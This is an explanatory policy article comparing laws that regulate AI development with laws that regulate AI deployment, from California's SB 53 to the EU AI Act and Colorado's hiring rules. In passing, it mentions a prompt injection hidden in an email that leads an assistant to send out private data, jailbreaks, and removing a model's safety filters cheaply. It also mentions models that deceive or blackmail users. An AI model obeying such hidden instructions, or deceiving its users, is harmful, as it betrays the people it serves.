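# Regulating AI Development versus Regulating Deployment

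## What development and deployment mean in AI law

AI regulation is the law governing how companies build, offer and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of the debate has concerned frontier models, general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Lawmakers can regulate the development of such a model, meaning the research, training and testing that produce it before anyone outside the company can use it. They can also regulate its deployment, which begins when the company makes the model available to outsiders. Statutes place the boundary between the two differently, and the person who "deploys" a model under European law is often not the person who deploys it under American law.

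A law can use five main instruments, alone or together. A ban forbids an activity. A licence requirement forbids it until an authority grants permission. A testing requirement makes a company check its model for dangerous abilities, and the law may make release depend on the result. Disclosure rules make the company report its plans, test results or accidents to a regulator or the public. Liability makes the company pay for harm, usually after a court finds that it took too little care.

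### Six stages in the life of a model

Suppose a large Californian company builds a frontier model called Heron. The work starts with research, in which staff devise training methods and try them on small models. Meanwhile, managers buy or rent the specialised chips that the full-sized model will need. Outsiders can see these chips but almost none of the research ideas. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops that two Washington think tanks held in the summer of 2023, noted that developers trained frontier models in large data centres run by a small number of companies. Governments could therefore require those companies to check who their biggest customers are. *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, lists stronger measures for this stage: limits on the distribution of training chips and a ban on publishing new training architectures.

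Most existing frontier AI laws don't cover the earliest stages of development. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies only once a company has trained or begun to train a frontier model (text from the legal archive AGORA). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that come before a product reaches the market or enters service.

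Next, in the training run, thousands of chips process a vast body of text and adjust Heron's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer then fine-tunes Heron with a shorter round of training on selected material, which might teach it to write better code or refuse dangerous requests. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the training run and fine-tuning, though critics consider this threshold a poor guide to danger.

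A company has to plan such a large training run well in advance, so a regulator can ask about it before it starts. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about planned and ongoing work on models above 10^26 operations, and about how they meant to protect the models from theft, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and Korinek, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Regulators could also require a licence at this stage, and PauseAI suggests demanding proof of safety before a company may train certain models. Toner and Fist thought a register of large models was practical immediately, but they judged training licences and compulsory tests premature because developers had no mature practices for managing the risks and agencies had too little capacity.

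Heron now works, but no customer has it. The company's engineers begin to use it for real tasks, including designing its successor. This is internal deployment, and it can last for months. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did. Employees may work with a version that lacks the safeguards customers will get and complies with any request. They may also let it run code on company servers or launch training runs. Kwon and Casper point out that once a model is released, regulators can learn about it from user complaints, outside researchers and the press, whether or not its maker cooperates. During internal use, regulators depend on what the company reports or an insider reveals.

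Laws and bills treat this stage in markedly different ways.

| Law or bill | What counts as release | What happens to internal use |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, enacted 2025) | Making the model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Large developers review risks before using a model "extensively" in house, and send the state summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, by default every three months |
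| RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Making the model available to a third party | Nearly the same duties as in California, plus registration of large developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, 2025) | Giving access outside the developer's custody | Developers hand over code, data and weights on request, but the bill's ban on non-compliant deployment does not reach internal use |
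| AI Act (European Union) | First supply on the EU market | "Own use" of an AI system counts as putting it into service; how far this covers a developer's internal use remains open |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, 2026) | Making the model available to a third party, except mainly to develop or evaluate it | Large developers explain how they decide on internal use, and the Secretary of Commerce can suspend it in an emergency |

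The uncertainty in Europe comes from the Act's distinction between a model and a system. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the phrase about own use applies to AI systems, meaning working software, and the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On that reading, the Act might not cover Heron. Kwon and Casper argue that it could still apply, because one of its recitals treats a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Engineers who connect Heron to the company's code and tools have arguably done that. Pistillo still calls coverage of internal deployment an open question.

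California's law explicitly covers internal use but does not define "extensively". The omission matters because a company may never make a single decision to deploy Heron internally. A few engineers try it, then a department relies on it, and eventually it has permission to change production code. Meanwhile, the company uses what it learns from this use to improve the model. Heron is then both in use and in development, so it does not clearly fit a law that has only two categories.

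Release is the stage most visible to regulators. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

The company can release Heron in two ways. It can run an online service, where customers send requests and receive answers while the weights stay on machines the company controls. The company can then watch for misuse, add a filter, block a customer or close the service. Or it can publish the weights, making Heron an open-weight model that anyone can download, run on their own hardware and fine-tune.

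A company can undo the release of Heron only if it offers the model as an online service. Article 3 distinguishes withdrawing an AI system, which stops further supply, from recalling it, which means getting it back or disabling it for those who already have it. The company can do both with an online model by cutting off access. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page, but it cannot disable the copies on other people's machines or stop their owners from copying them again. Safeguards may not survive publication either. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which less than $200 of technical resources was enough to remove the safety filters from one of Meta's open models. The company also loses the power to withdraw an online model if someone steals the weights, which is one reason to regulate a developer's security before release.

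A company may first offer a model as an online service and publish its weights later. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists releasing the weights as one of the changes to a deployed model that can require a new risk assessment and public report. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. It was still in committee that September.

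In the fifth stage, a software vendor builds Heron into a tool that ranks job applicants. European law calls the vendor a downstream provider. A regulator can inspect the tool, its instructions and its advertised purpose. For products that the AI Act classes as high-risk, it can also demand a conformity assessment, in which the provider demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor may also do some development itself by fine-tuning Heron on past hiring decisions, which raises the question of whether it counts as a frontier developer. Under one version of SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, a fine-tuned model would have counted as newly covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That is far more than a vendor of hiring software would need.

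Finally, an employer buys the tool and uses it to reject candidates. The people affected can complain, and a regulator or court can examine the decisions. Use-based rules, which depend on what someone does with an AI system, apply at this stage, as do older laws on discrimination, fraud and negligence. In the EU, the employer is the "deployer", because Article 3 gives that name to whoever uses a system under its own authority outside private life. In California, deployment happened two stages earlier, when the developer released Heron. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan uses both senses: developers publish reports when "deploying" a frontier model, while states keep their "deployment-based regulation of deployers and users".

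### Duties that straddle the line

A required test before release is hard to classify as regulation of either development or deployment. Suppose a statute makes the company check whether Heron could help someone build a biological weapon. The duty falls on the developer, and its staff do the work before any customer has the model. Under SB 53, even letting outside evaluators test Heron is not deployment. Yet a bad result may have legal consequences only at release, when the company must hold Heron back or add safeguards. It can still go on training the model and using it in house. Opponents who call the requirement a restriction on developers and supporters who call it a condition of sale are therefore both describing it fairly.

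Anderljung and Korinek compare such rules with aviation, where a regulator approves a new aeroplane before it flies and separate rules govern pilots, maintenance and passengers. For the riskiest models, they would require the company to prove to a regulator that the risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires much less. A large developer must write and publish its own risk thresholds and then abide by them. The FRONTIER Act would go somewhat further by making the biggest developers hire government-licensed assessors to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The models themselves would not need a licence.

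Liability is even harder to classify as regulation of development or deployment. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and would have let California's attorney general seek damages if they did not. A court would act only after the harm, but a company that expects to owe damages may change what it releases or decide not to train a model. For this reason, PauseAI concedes that liability does not fit any single level of its scheme.

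A drafter can avoid the problem by listing each activity separately. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers "development, deployment, or internal use", so the Secretary of Commerce could suspend Heron's activity without first deciding which of the three it was. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable on a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk.

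In other cases, the label determines who may legislate. An earlier draft from the same sponsors would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws "related to AI development" for three years, in Mollenkamp's words (CQ-Roll Call, June 2026). Whether a state could still require a test before release would then have depended on where development ends. The July bill instead lists the subjects states could no longer regulate, including frontier developers' transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, and lets states keep their rules on use.

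### How the dispute took shape

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought these questions to legislatures. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed licences for the most capable models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. That July, a white paper by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors gave supporters of the first approach the term "frontier" for highly capable models that might endanger public safety. Toner and Fist noticed that the word can mean either the most advanced models at a given time, a group whose membership keeps changing, or every model above some level of risk, a group that only grows.

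Governments took up parts of the idea within months. Biden's order was one example. In November, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration on the potential for catastrophic harm from frontier models. In December, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a special category for models that pose "systemic risk".

Those who replied that only applications need rules appealed to innovation, arguing that developers should be free to experiment without licences and large numbers of technical standards. Defenders of model-based rules, which depend on a property of the model such as its training compute, answered that such rules spare users, who far outnumber developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt both claims. They argue that use-based rules can also burden development by deterring customers, and that properties of a model are an unstable basis for law.

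By 2026 the proposals covered earlier stages of development. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. A summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place.

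Three positions now compete. Those who would regulate uses want companies free to build models, with the law stepping in where someone applies AI to a task such as hiring or lending. Supporters of rules on frontier developers would let development continue but attach duties to it before release, such as testing, security and disclosure, and in some versions a licence. Advocates of restricting frontier research would ban some development or deliberately slow it, above all the use of AI to build more capable AI. They disagree chiefly about:

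- whether a law can define the development it restricts without missing dangerous work or catching harmless work;
- whether serious harm can arise before a model's release, through internal use, theft or loss of control;
- whether restrictions in the United States and Europe would hand the lead to China;
- how much the rules would cost companies with different profit margins, and whether those margins explain what the companies lobby for.

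## The case for regulating uses and leaving development free

If the law regulated only the uses of AI, Heron's developer could train and release the model without a licence. The employer that uses a tool built on Heron to reject applicants would have to obey discrimination law, and perhaps further rules written for AI.

Matt Perault, of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in January 2025 for regulating how AI is used and leaving its development free. His firm invests in technology start-ups, so it stands to gain if young AI companies avoid rules on development. Jeremy Howard made a similar argument in April 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. He also had a stake, as co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI.

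Supporters can disagree about how much new law is needed. Perault (2025) argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that existing statutes forbid most of the harmful conduct and that governments should focus on enforcing them. Legislators in the European Union and Colorado went further and wrote special duties for AI used in decisions about jobs, loans and other important matters. Someone can accept Perault's arguments against regulating models and still find those duties excessive.

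### Why start with uses

The same model can draft a job advert or a fraudulent email, and its developer can't know which one a customer will ask for. Supporters of regulating uses therefore think the law should deal with the person who sends the email. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), wrote that a model's creator can't prevent every harmful use, just as the developer of a web browser or a calculator can't. He wanted rules for high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Perault argues that rules on model building don't directly protect consumers, because a fraudster's liability doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

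Tests before release have limits for a similar reason. In May 2026, Fortune (2026) published the argument that no certifier could foresee every tool an AI system might use, since some of those tools do not exist when the system is tested, and that systems should instead be evaluated continuously in real-world use. This is a good objection to any single test meant to establish permanently that a model is safe. It is weaker against a test for one dangerous ability, such as helping to build a biological weapon, because the tester can find that ability without predicting everything else customers will do.

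Perault also compares models with other general-purpose tools. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and no separate legal regime dictates how to make hammers. He sees a closer parallel in the internet, where engineers were free to build on TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data, and on the protocols behind websites and email. The law held developers, application providers and users responsible for breaking it, whatever technology they used.

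Critics answer that many dangerous products, including aeroplanes, face rules at several stages. Medicines need approval before sale, and further rules limit who may prescribe them. For AI, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the different approach used in banking, where regulators supervise the whole institution because a failure in its processes can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

Perault's side can reply that a regulator can test a drug against its known purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose. That is a reasonable argument against trying to approve a model for every use. But a model is still not much like a hammer, because it can carry out tasks by itself and can have abilities that its maker discovers only after making it. The proposal in Fortune also has a difficulty, because it bases its rules for AI on those for driving and practising medicine, and drivers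 and doctors need licences before they start.

The argument from existing law is stronger. Perault points out that statutes on fraud, civil rights, competition and deceptive trade contain no exception for AI. He accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a law on model development. Colorado's legislators included the same principle in their 2026 statute, under which using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim.

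Violations of the older law are hard to prove because an applicant may never learn that an employer used a screening tool, let alone which information hurt her application. Use-based statutes therefore add requirements for notices and explanations. Perault is open to such additions if they address risks for which there is evidence and their benefits exceed their costs. Enforcement also needs money, and Colorado has provided little. Its legislators gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new statute would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

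Perault and Howard both expect rules on development to favour large companies. Perault argues that a big developer can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, while a start-up already struggles to get computing power and skilled staff. If only a few companies can build models, consumers will have less choice.

Defenders of rules on frontier developers reply that a threshold can spare small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to developers above a revenue threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover only companies spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A threshold set in training compute protects start-ups less reliably, because smaller firms can afford to reach it as computing gets cheaper. Legislators amended SB 1047 for this reason, so that it would cover a model only if its training compute also cost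 at least $100 million. Use-based laws do not automatically spare small firms either, and Colorado's has no exemption based on size.

Nobody can recall the weights of an open-weight model once they are published, so a licence requirement would bind the companies that apply for licences but not people who run downloaded copies. A government can still prosecute a fraudster or fine an employer on its own territory, whichever model they used. In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with free-speech protections.

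If a developer cannot take a model back, a regulator's last chance to prevent its misuse comes before publication, which can be a reason to regulate development. Rules on use also mainly constrain people who are willing to comply, since a criminal running an open-weight model at home will not file a risk assessment. Supporters of use-based rules can answer that criminals ignore other laws too, and that criminal law relies on punishing them afterwards. That is an adequate response to most fraud but a poor one to an attack that kills thousands of people.

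### A hiring tool under the EU's high-risk rules

The high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act are a detailed example of use-based regulation. The Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended purpose. It bans a few practices, classes other purposes as high-risk, and leaves most software with few or no duties. The high-risk list in Annex III includes recruitment and deciding who gets into a school or university.

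The vendor's tool is a high-risk system because the vendor sells it for ranking job applicants. Heron's power alone does not put it in that category. Some tools on the list are exempt because they perform only a narrow procedural task, but the vendor's tool does not qualify for that exemption because it profiles people.

Legislators have postponed these rules, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. From then on the vendor, as provider, must:

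- run a risk-management process throughout the tool's life;
- check that the data used to train and test it are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for bias in them;
- write technical documentation and make the tool record its operation automatically;
- design it so that a person can oversee it and override its results;
- achieve suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
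- give the employer instructions that explain the tool's limits;
- carry out a conformity assessment, which for a hiring tool the vendor does itself, then sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database;
- monitor the tool after sale, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules.

The employer, as deployer, has less to do. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises its duties. The employer must:

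- use the tool according to the vendor's instructions;
- give the job of overseeing it to competent people;
- make sure that any data it feeds in are suitable;
- monitor the tool, and tell the vendor and the authorities about risks or incidents;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the tool in decisions about them.

Before using such a system on its staff, an employer must also inform them and their representatives, under Article 26 as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

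Companies need more than a written policy to meet these duties. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns them that an organisational chart does not prove human oversight. They need a named reviewer with authority to intervene, a rule about when to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

Suppose the tool marks down applicants who have taken career breaks, and the employer notices that it shortlists few mothers returning to work. The employer can stop using the tool, review the rejections and alert the vendor, which must find the cause and correct it. If the fault is in Heron itself, the vendor depends on Heron's developer. A separate part of the Act requires the developer to document the model's capabilities and limits for companies that build on it.

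An employer can also take on the vendor's duties. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead of buying a hiring tool, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. The Act then treats the employer as the provider, and it must fulfil every duty on the longer list.

The EU's rules therefore leave only some development free. Before selling the tool, the vendor has to examine its data, design for oversight and assess the tool, all of which is development work. Researchers disagree about the effect on innovation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, cites Luca Holst and colleagues, who found that some transparency requirements may affect innovation, and Karin Väyrynen and colleagues, who argue that the Act "sets guardrails, not barriers" and could increase public trust. The high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply, so neither group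 could observe them in operation.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. It imposed a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The law never took effect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry warned it would drive companies away from the state. The AI developer xAI challenged the law in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

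The new statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is much narrower. It omits the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It relies mainly on disclosure and review. The vendor of the hiring tool must tell employers the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. The employer must notify applicants that it uses such a tool, and a prominent public notice is enough.

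If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant may then correct inaccurate personal data and ask a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the result and may not default to the tool's output. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. Applicants can still sue under older discrimination law.

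As of early December 2026, the statute was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general had to adopt detailed rules by that date. His department published a draft in August, revised it in October and held a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that companies would see the final rules only shortly before having to obey them. He asked for at least twelve months' notice. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

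The lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that the suit might delay the new law. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the case was continuing and enforcement remained suspended. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date.

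Texas followed a similar path. In December 2024, Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. According to Pluribus News, the bill borrowed heavily from Colorado's first law, and it would have kept the duties that Colorado later dropped. Fortune (2025) contrasted its main concern, discrimination, with the catastrophic risks that SB 1047 addressed. Legislators stopped actively considering HB 1709 in March 2025 and passed a different bill, HB 149, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Capriglione told IAPP that the enacted law deals with harm from the misuse of AI, whereas Colorado's law, then still the 2024 version, regulated high-risk uses.

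| | Colorado SB 26-189 | Texas HB 1709 |
|---|---|---|
| When a tool is covered | Its output is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome | It is likely to alter the decision and counts for more than any other factor |
| Vendor's main duties | Describe uses, limits and training data; announce important updates | Take reasonable care against discrimination; give customers a detailed risk report; adopt a risk-management policy |
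| Employer's main duties | Give notice; explain rejections; offer data correction and human review | Take reasonable care; assess the tool's impact every year; disclose its use |
| Small businesses | Covered | Exempt |
| Status in December 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Never enacted |

The first row can matter as much as the list of duties. If the tool ranks 400 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking alone eliminates the other 380, so both texts would probably cover the tool's use on those 380. For the top 20, the recruiter also considers CVs and interviews. Colorado's law still applies if the ranking affected who got the job, but the Texas bill would have applied only if the ranking counted for more than anything else.

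California uses a different test in privacy rules that also take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, those rules cover a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not apply to the top 20 if the recruiter understood the ranking, had authority to depart from it and considered other relevant information.

### How use rules can burden development

Ball and Ramakrishnan use HB 1709 to argue that rules on use may burden AI more than rules on models do. They estimate that only five to ten American companies build frontier systems, whereas a use-based law can reach every company that applies AI to a decision the law lists. The cost of compliance may lose developers some customers and lead companies that do buy AI to let only senior managers decide where to use it. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would slow the spread of new uses, which usually depends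 on many people experimenting.

A small business that advertises a job on social media illustrates the problem. An algorithm chooses who sees the advert, so it arguably influences access to employment. The business might therefore have to write an impact assessment before posting the advert.

The example does not match HB 1709 very well. The bill exempted small businesses and covered only systems that outweighed every other factor in a decision. A large employer might still have had the problem if a court treated showing the advert as a decision in its own right, because the algorithm would then be the main factor. The bill was also unclear about whether it protected job applicants at all. It listed employment among the decisions it covered, but its definition of a consumer excluded anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context".

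Better drafting can remove some of these burdens. Colorado's 2026 law excludes advertising and tools that people use solely to draft or summarise information for human review. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots if nobody markets or sets them up for important decisions about people and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The developer of such a chatbot can avoid the law by including that ban in its terms, which comes close to what Perault wants.

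A law triggered by how AI is used can still regulate development. HB 1709 would have required developers to keep detailed records of the data used to train generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The draft rules that Colorado published in August extended duties to "midstream developers", according to Byte Back. Whether a use-based law costs more than a model-based one depends on the texts of the laws, and Ball and Ramakrishnan base their comparison largely on a bill that never took effect.

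They also doubt that legislators can predict which uses will matter. General-purpose models may open up new scientific, commercial and military activities, and a rule written today may build in assumptions about how people ought to work. Supporters of use-based rules can reply that the law need not predict the technology, because being refused a loan has much the same effect whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or Heron made the decision. This reply works for familiar decisions about individuals, but it offers little help with activities that do not exist yet.

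### Flaws that users cannot repair

Another criticism is that users are poorly placed to handle problems that begin in training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a model that deceives people or pursues aims its developer did not intend. Users generally cannot detect such a tendency or deal with it competently, and they may be its victims. It makes little sense to place the legal duty on a person whom the AI system might blackmail.

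Supporters of use-based rules reply that the law can make suppliers pay for more ordinary defects. In a discrimination case under Colorado's law, a court divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other, except that a developer that met its disclosure duties may do so for uses it never intended. A vendor that expects to pay for discrimination caused by its hiring tool has a reason to fix the tool before selling it.

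However, the remedy may not apply to the company that built the underlying model. A developer is liable in such a case only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. If the vendor built Heron into its tool without the knowledge of Heron's developer, Colorado's law does not treat Heron's developer as a developer of the tool.

Use-based rules could also cover what an AI company does with its own model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such rules could address some of the risks if a developer used a model to trade on financial markets. But the law would have to list the activity first. Colorado's law covers decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. Under that law, Heron's developer would have the same duties as any other employer if it used the model to choose its own staff, but no duties if it used the model to design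 a more powerful successor.

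## The case for rules on developers before release

Supporters of rules before release want the law to apply to Heron's developer while the company still controls every copy of the model. They argue that a few companies can find and fix faults that millions of users cannot.

In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges Britain's Labour government to regulate developers before release, chiefly because they are the ones able to change their models. Suppose the government wants the AI model Heron to resist jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get a model past its safeguards. It can require this once, from the company that trains Heron, or thousands of times, from businesses that build on Heron and have neither the expertise nor the access to change it. Car safety law already works at both levels, with rules for drivers and a requirement that manufacturers fit seatbelts.

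The argument works best for faults that every copy of Heron shares, and less well where the harm depends on circumstances the developer can't see. The vendor's hiring tool may treat one employer's applicants fairly and another's unfairly, and Heron's developer has no way to check. Ritchie therefore wants rules on both models and their uses.

### The argument of 2023

The white paper that popularised the term "frontier" in July 2023 also made the fullest early case for these rules. Anderljung and Korinek wrote it with 22 co-authors, several of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies with a direct interest in the rules. They thought no model then in use posed a severe risk to public safety, but that regulators should assume the next generation might. They described three problems that rules on particular uses would not solve.

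The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that a developer may not know what its model can do. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Language models abruptly became able to unscramble words and answer questions in Farsi, although some researchers doubt that such jumps are real. Skills can also emerge after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems, and a model can do more once someone connects it to a search engine. If Heron can help design a pathogen and nobody knows it yet, a law that applies only to hospitals and banks won't stop a user at home from discovering it.

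Safeguards also fail, a difficulty the white paper calls the "deployment safety problem". Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways around the refusals. An attacker can hide instructions in an email so that an AI assistant reading it sends out the recipient's private data. Stricter refusals would block some legitimate uses.

The "proliferation problem" is that dangerous abilities spread. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could misuse one than could build one. Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers that February, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Other researchers took about two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures. Anderljung and Korinek warn that such cases may not be typical.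 Still, someone can steal a model before its release, and a law on uses would then apply only to the thief.

The dangerous abilities described in the white paper were mostly hypothetical. Ritchie recounts that by 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of new security vulnerabilities, and the company had judged it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic chose which businesses could use Mythos first to prepare their defences. The episode supports the claim that developers can find dangers early, but it also shows that a company may act on them without being legally required to, as opponents of new law can fairly point out. Ritchie objects that executives made a decision affecting the British public over which the British government had no formal influence.

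Anderljung and Korinek proposed three building blocks for dealing with the three problems: a process for writing safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply.

Their suggested standards tie release to the results of a risk assessment. If the assessors were confident that Heron posed no severe risk, these rules would place no further restrictions on its release. If they had real doubts, the company would monitor Heron closely after release, perhaps for 12 months. If Heron had both dangerous and safe uses, the company would check customers' identities and restrict fine-tuning. If the company could not reliably contain Heron's severe risks, it would not release the model and would consider deleting it.

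Since 2023, legislators have tried or proposed several ways to enforce such standards, ranging in strictness from making companies publish a plan to making them ask permission.

### Disclosure and outside audits

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking SB 53, including for not following its own published safety plan. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Such rules cost little and give regulators information they could not get by using the model, but a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

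The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

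Outside auditors can check whether a company followed its safety plan or judge whether the plan is good enough. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, called for both. It covered developers with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The text, published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would have made them hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization" for a review every six months. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the organisation would have had seven days to tell the government.

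The two representatives revised these provisions in the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan sets out three tiers, each carrying the duties of the tier below:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations publishes a report on each new model and notifies the government of critical safety incidents.
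- A developer with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years, also publishes a safety framework and pays for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, again over three years, also hires a licensed organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

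A company that had spent $9 billion could pass its audit by following a mediocre framework, as long as the framework met minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. The largest companies would face a stricter review, but that review weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

Assessors have a reason to please the companies that hire them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an applicant for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the flaw and the developer ignored its advice. The bill would also shield licensed organisations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those brought by or on behalf of victims who suffered death or serious injury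 through wilful misconduct. With so few lawsuits allowed, the threat of losing the licence would have to be the main incentive for assessors to be honest.

Six companies have accepted outside audits without a statute. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The companies must choose their auditors before minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

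### Duties of care and the power to block a release

California's SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model, or used it internally for ordinary work, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

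Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by their size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

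The first objection is serious, and it applies to most rules with a compute threshold. The second is weaker against this bill, which concerned harms such as biological attacks. A model that can help someone carry out such an attack is dangerous even if no hospital or bank ever uses it. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure and contains no general duty of care.

The idea returned in a Senate draft bill by Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In mid-September the negotiators were still discussing how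 much power the government should have and who should run the tests. According to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), no other AI safety bill had a chance of passing before 2027.

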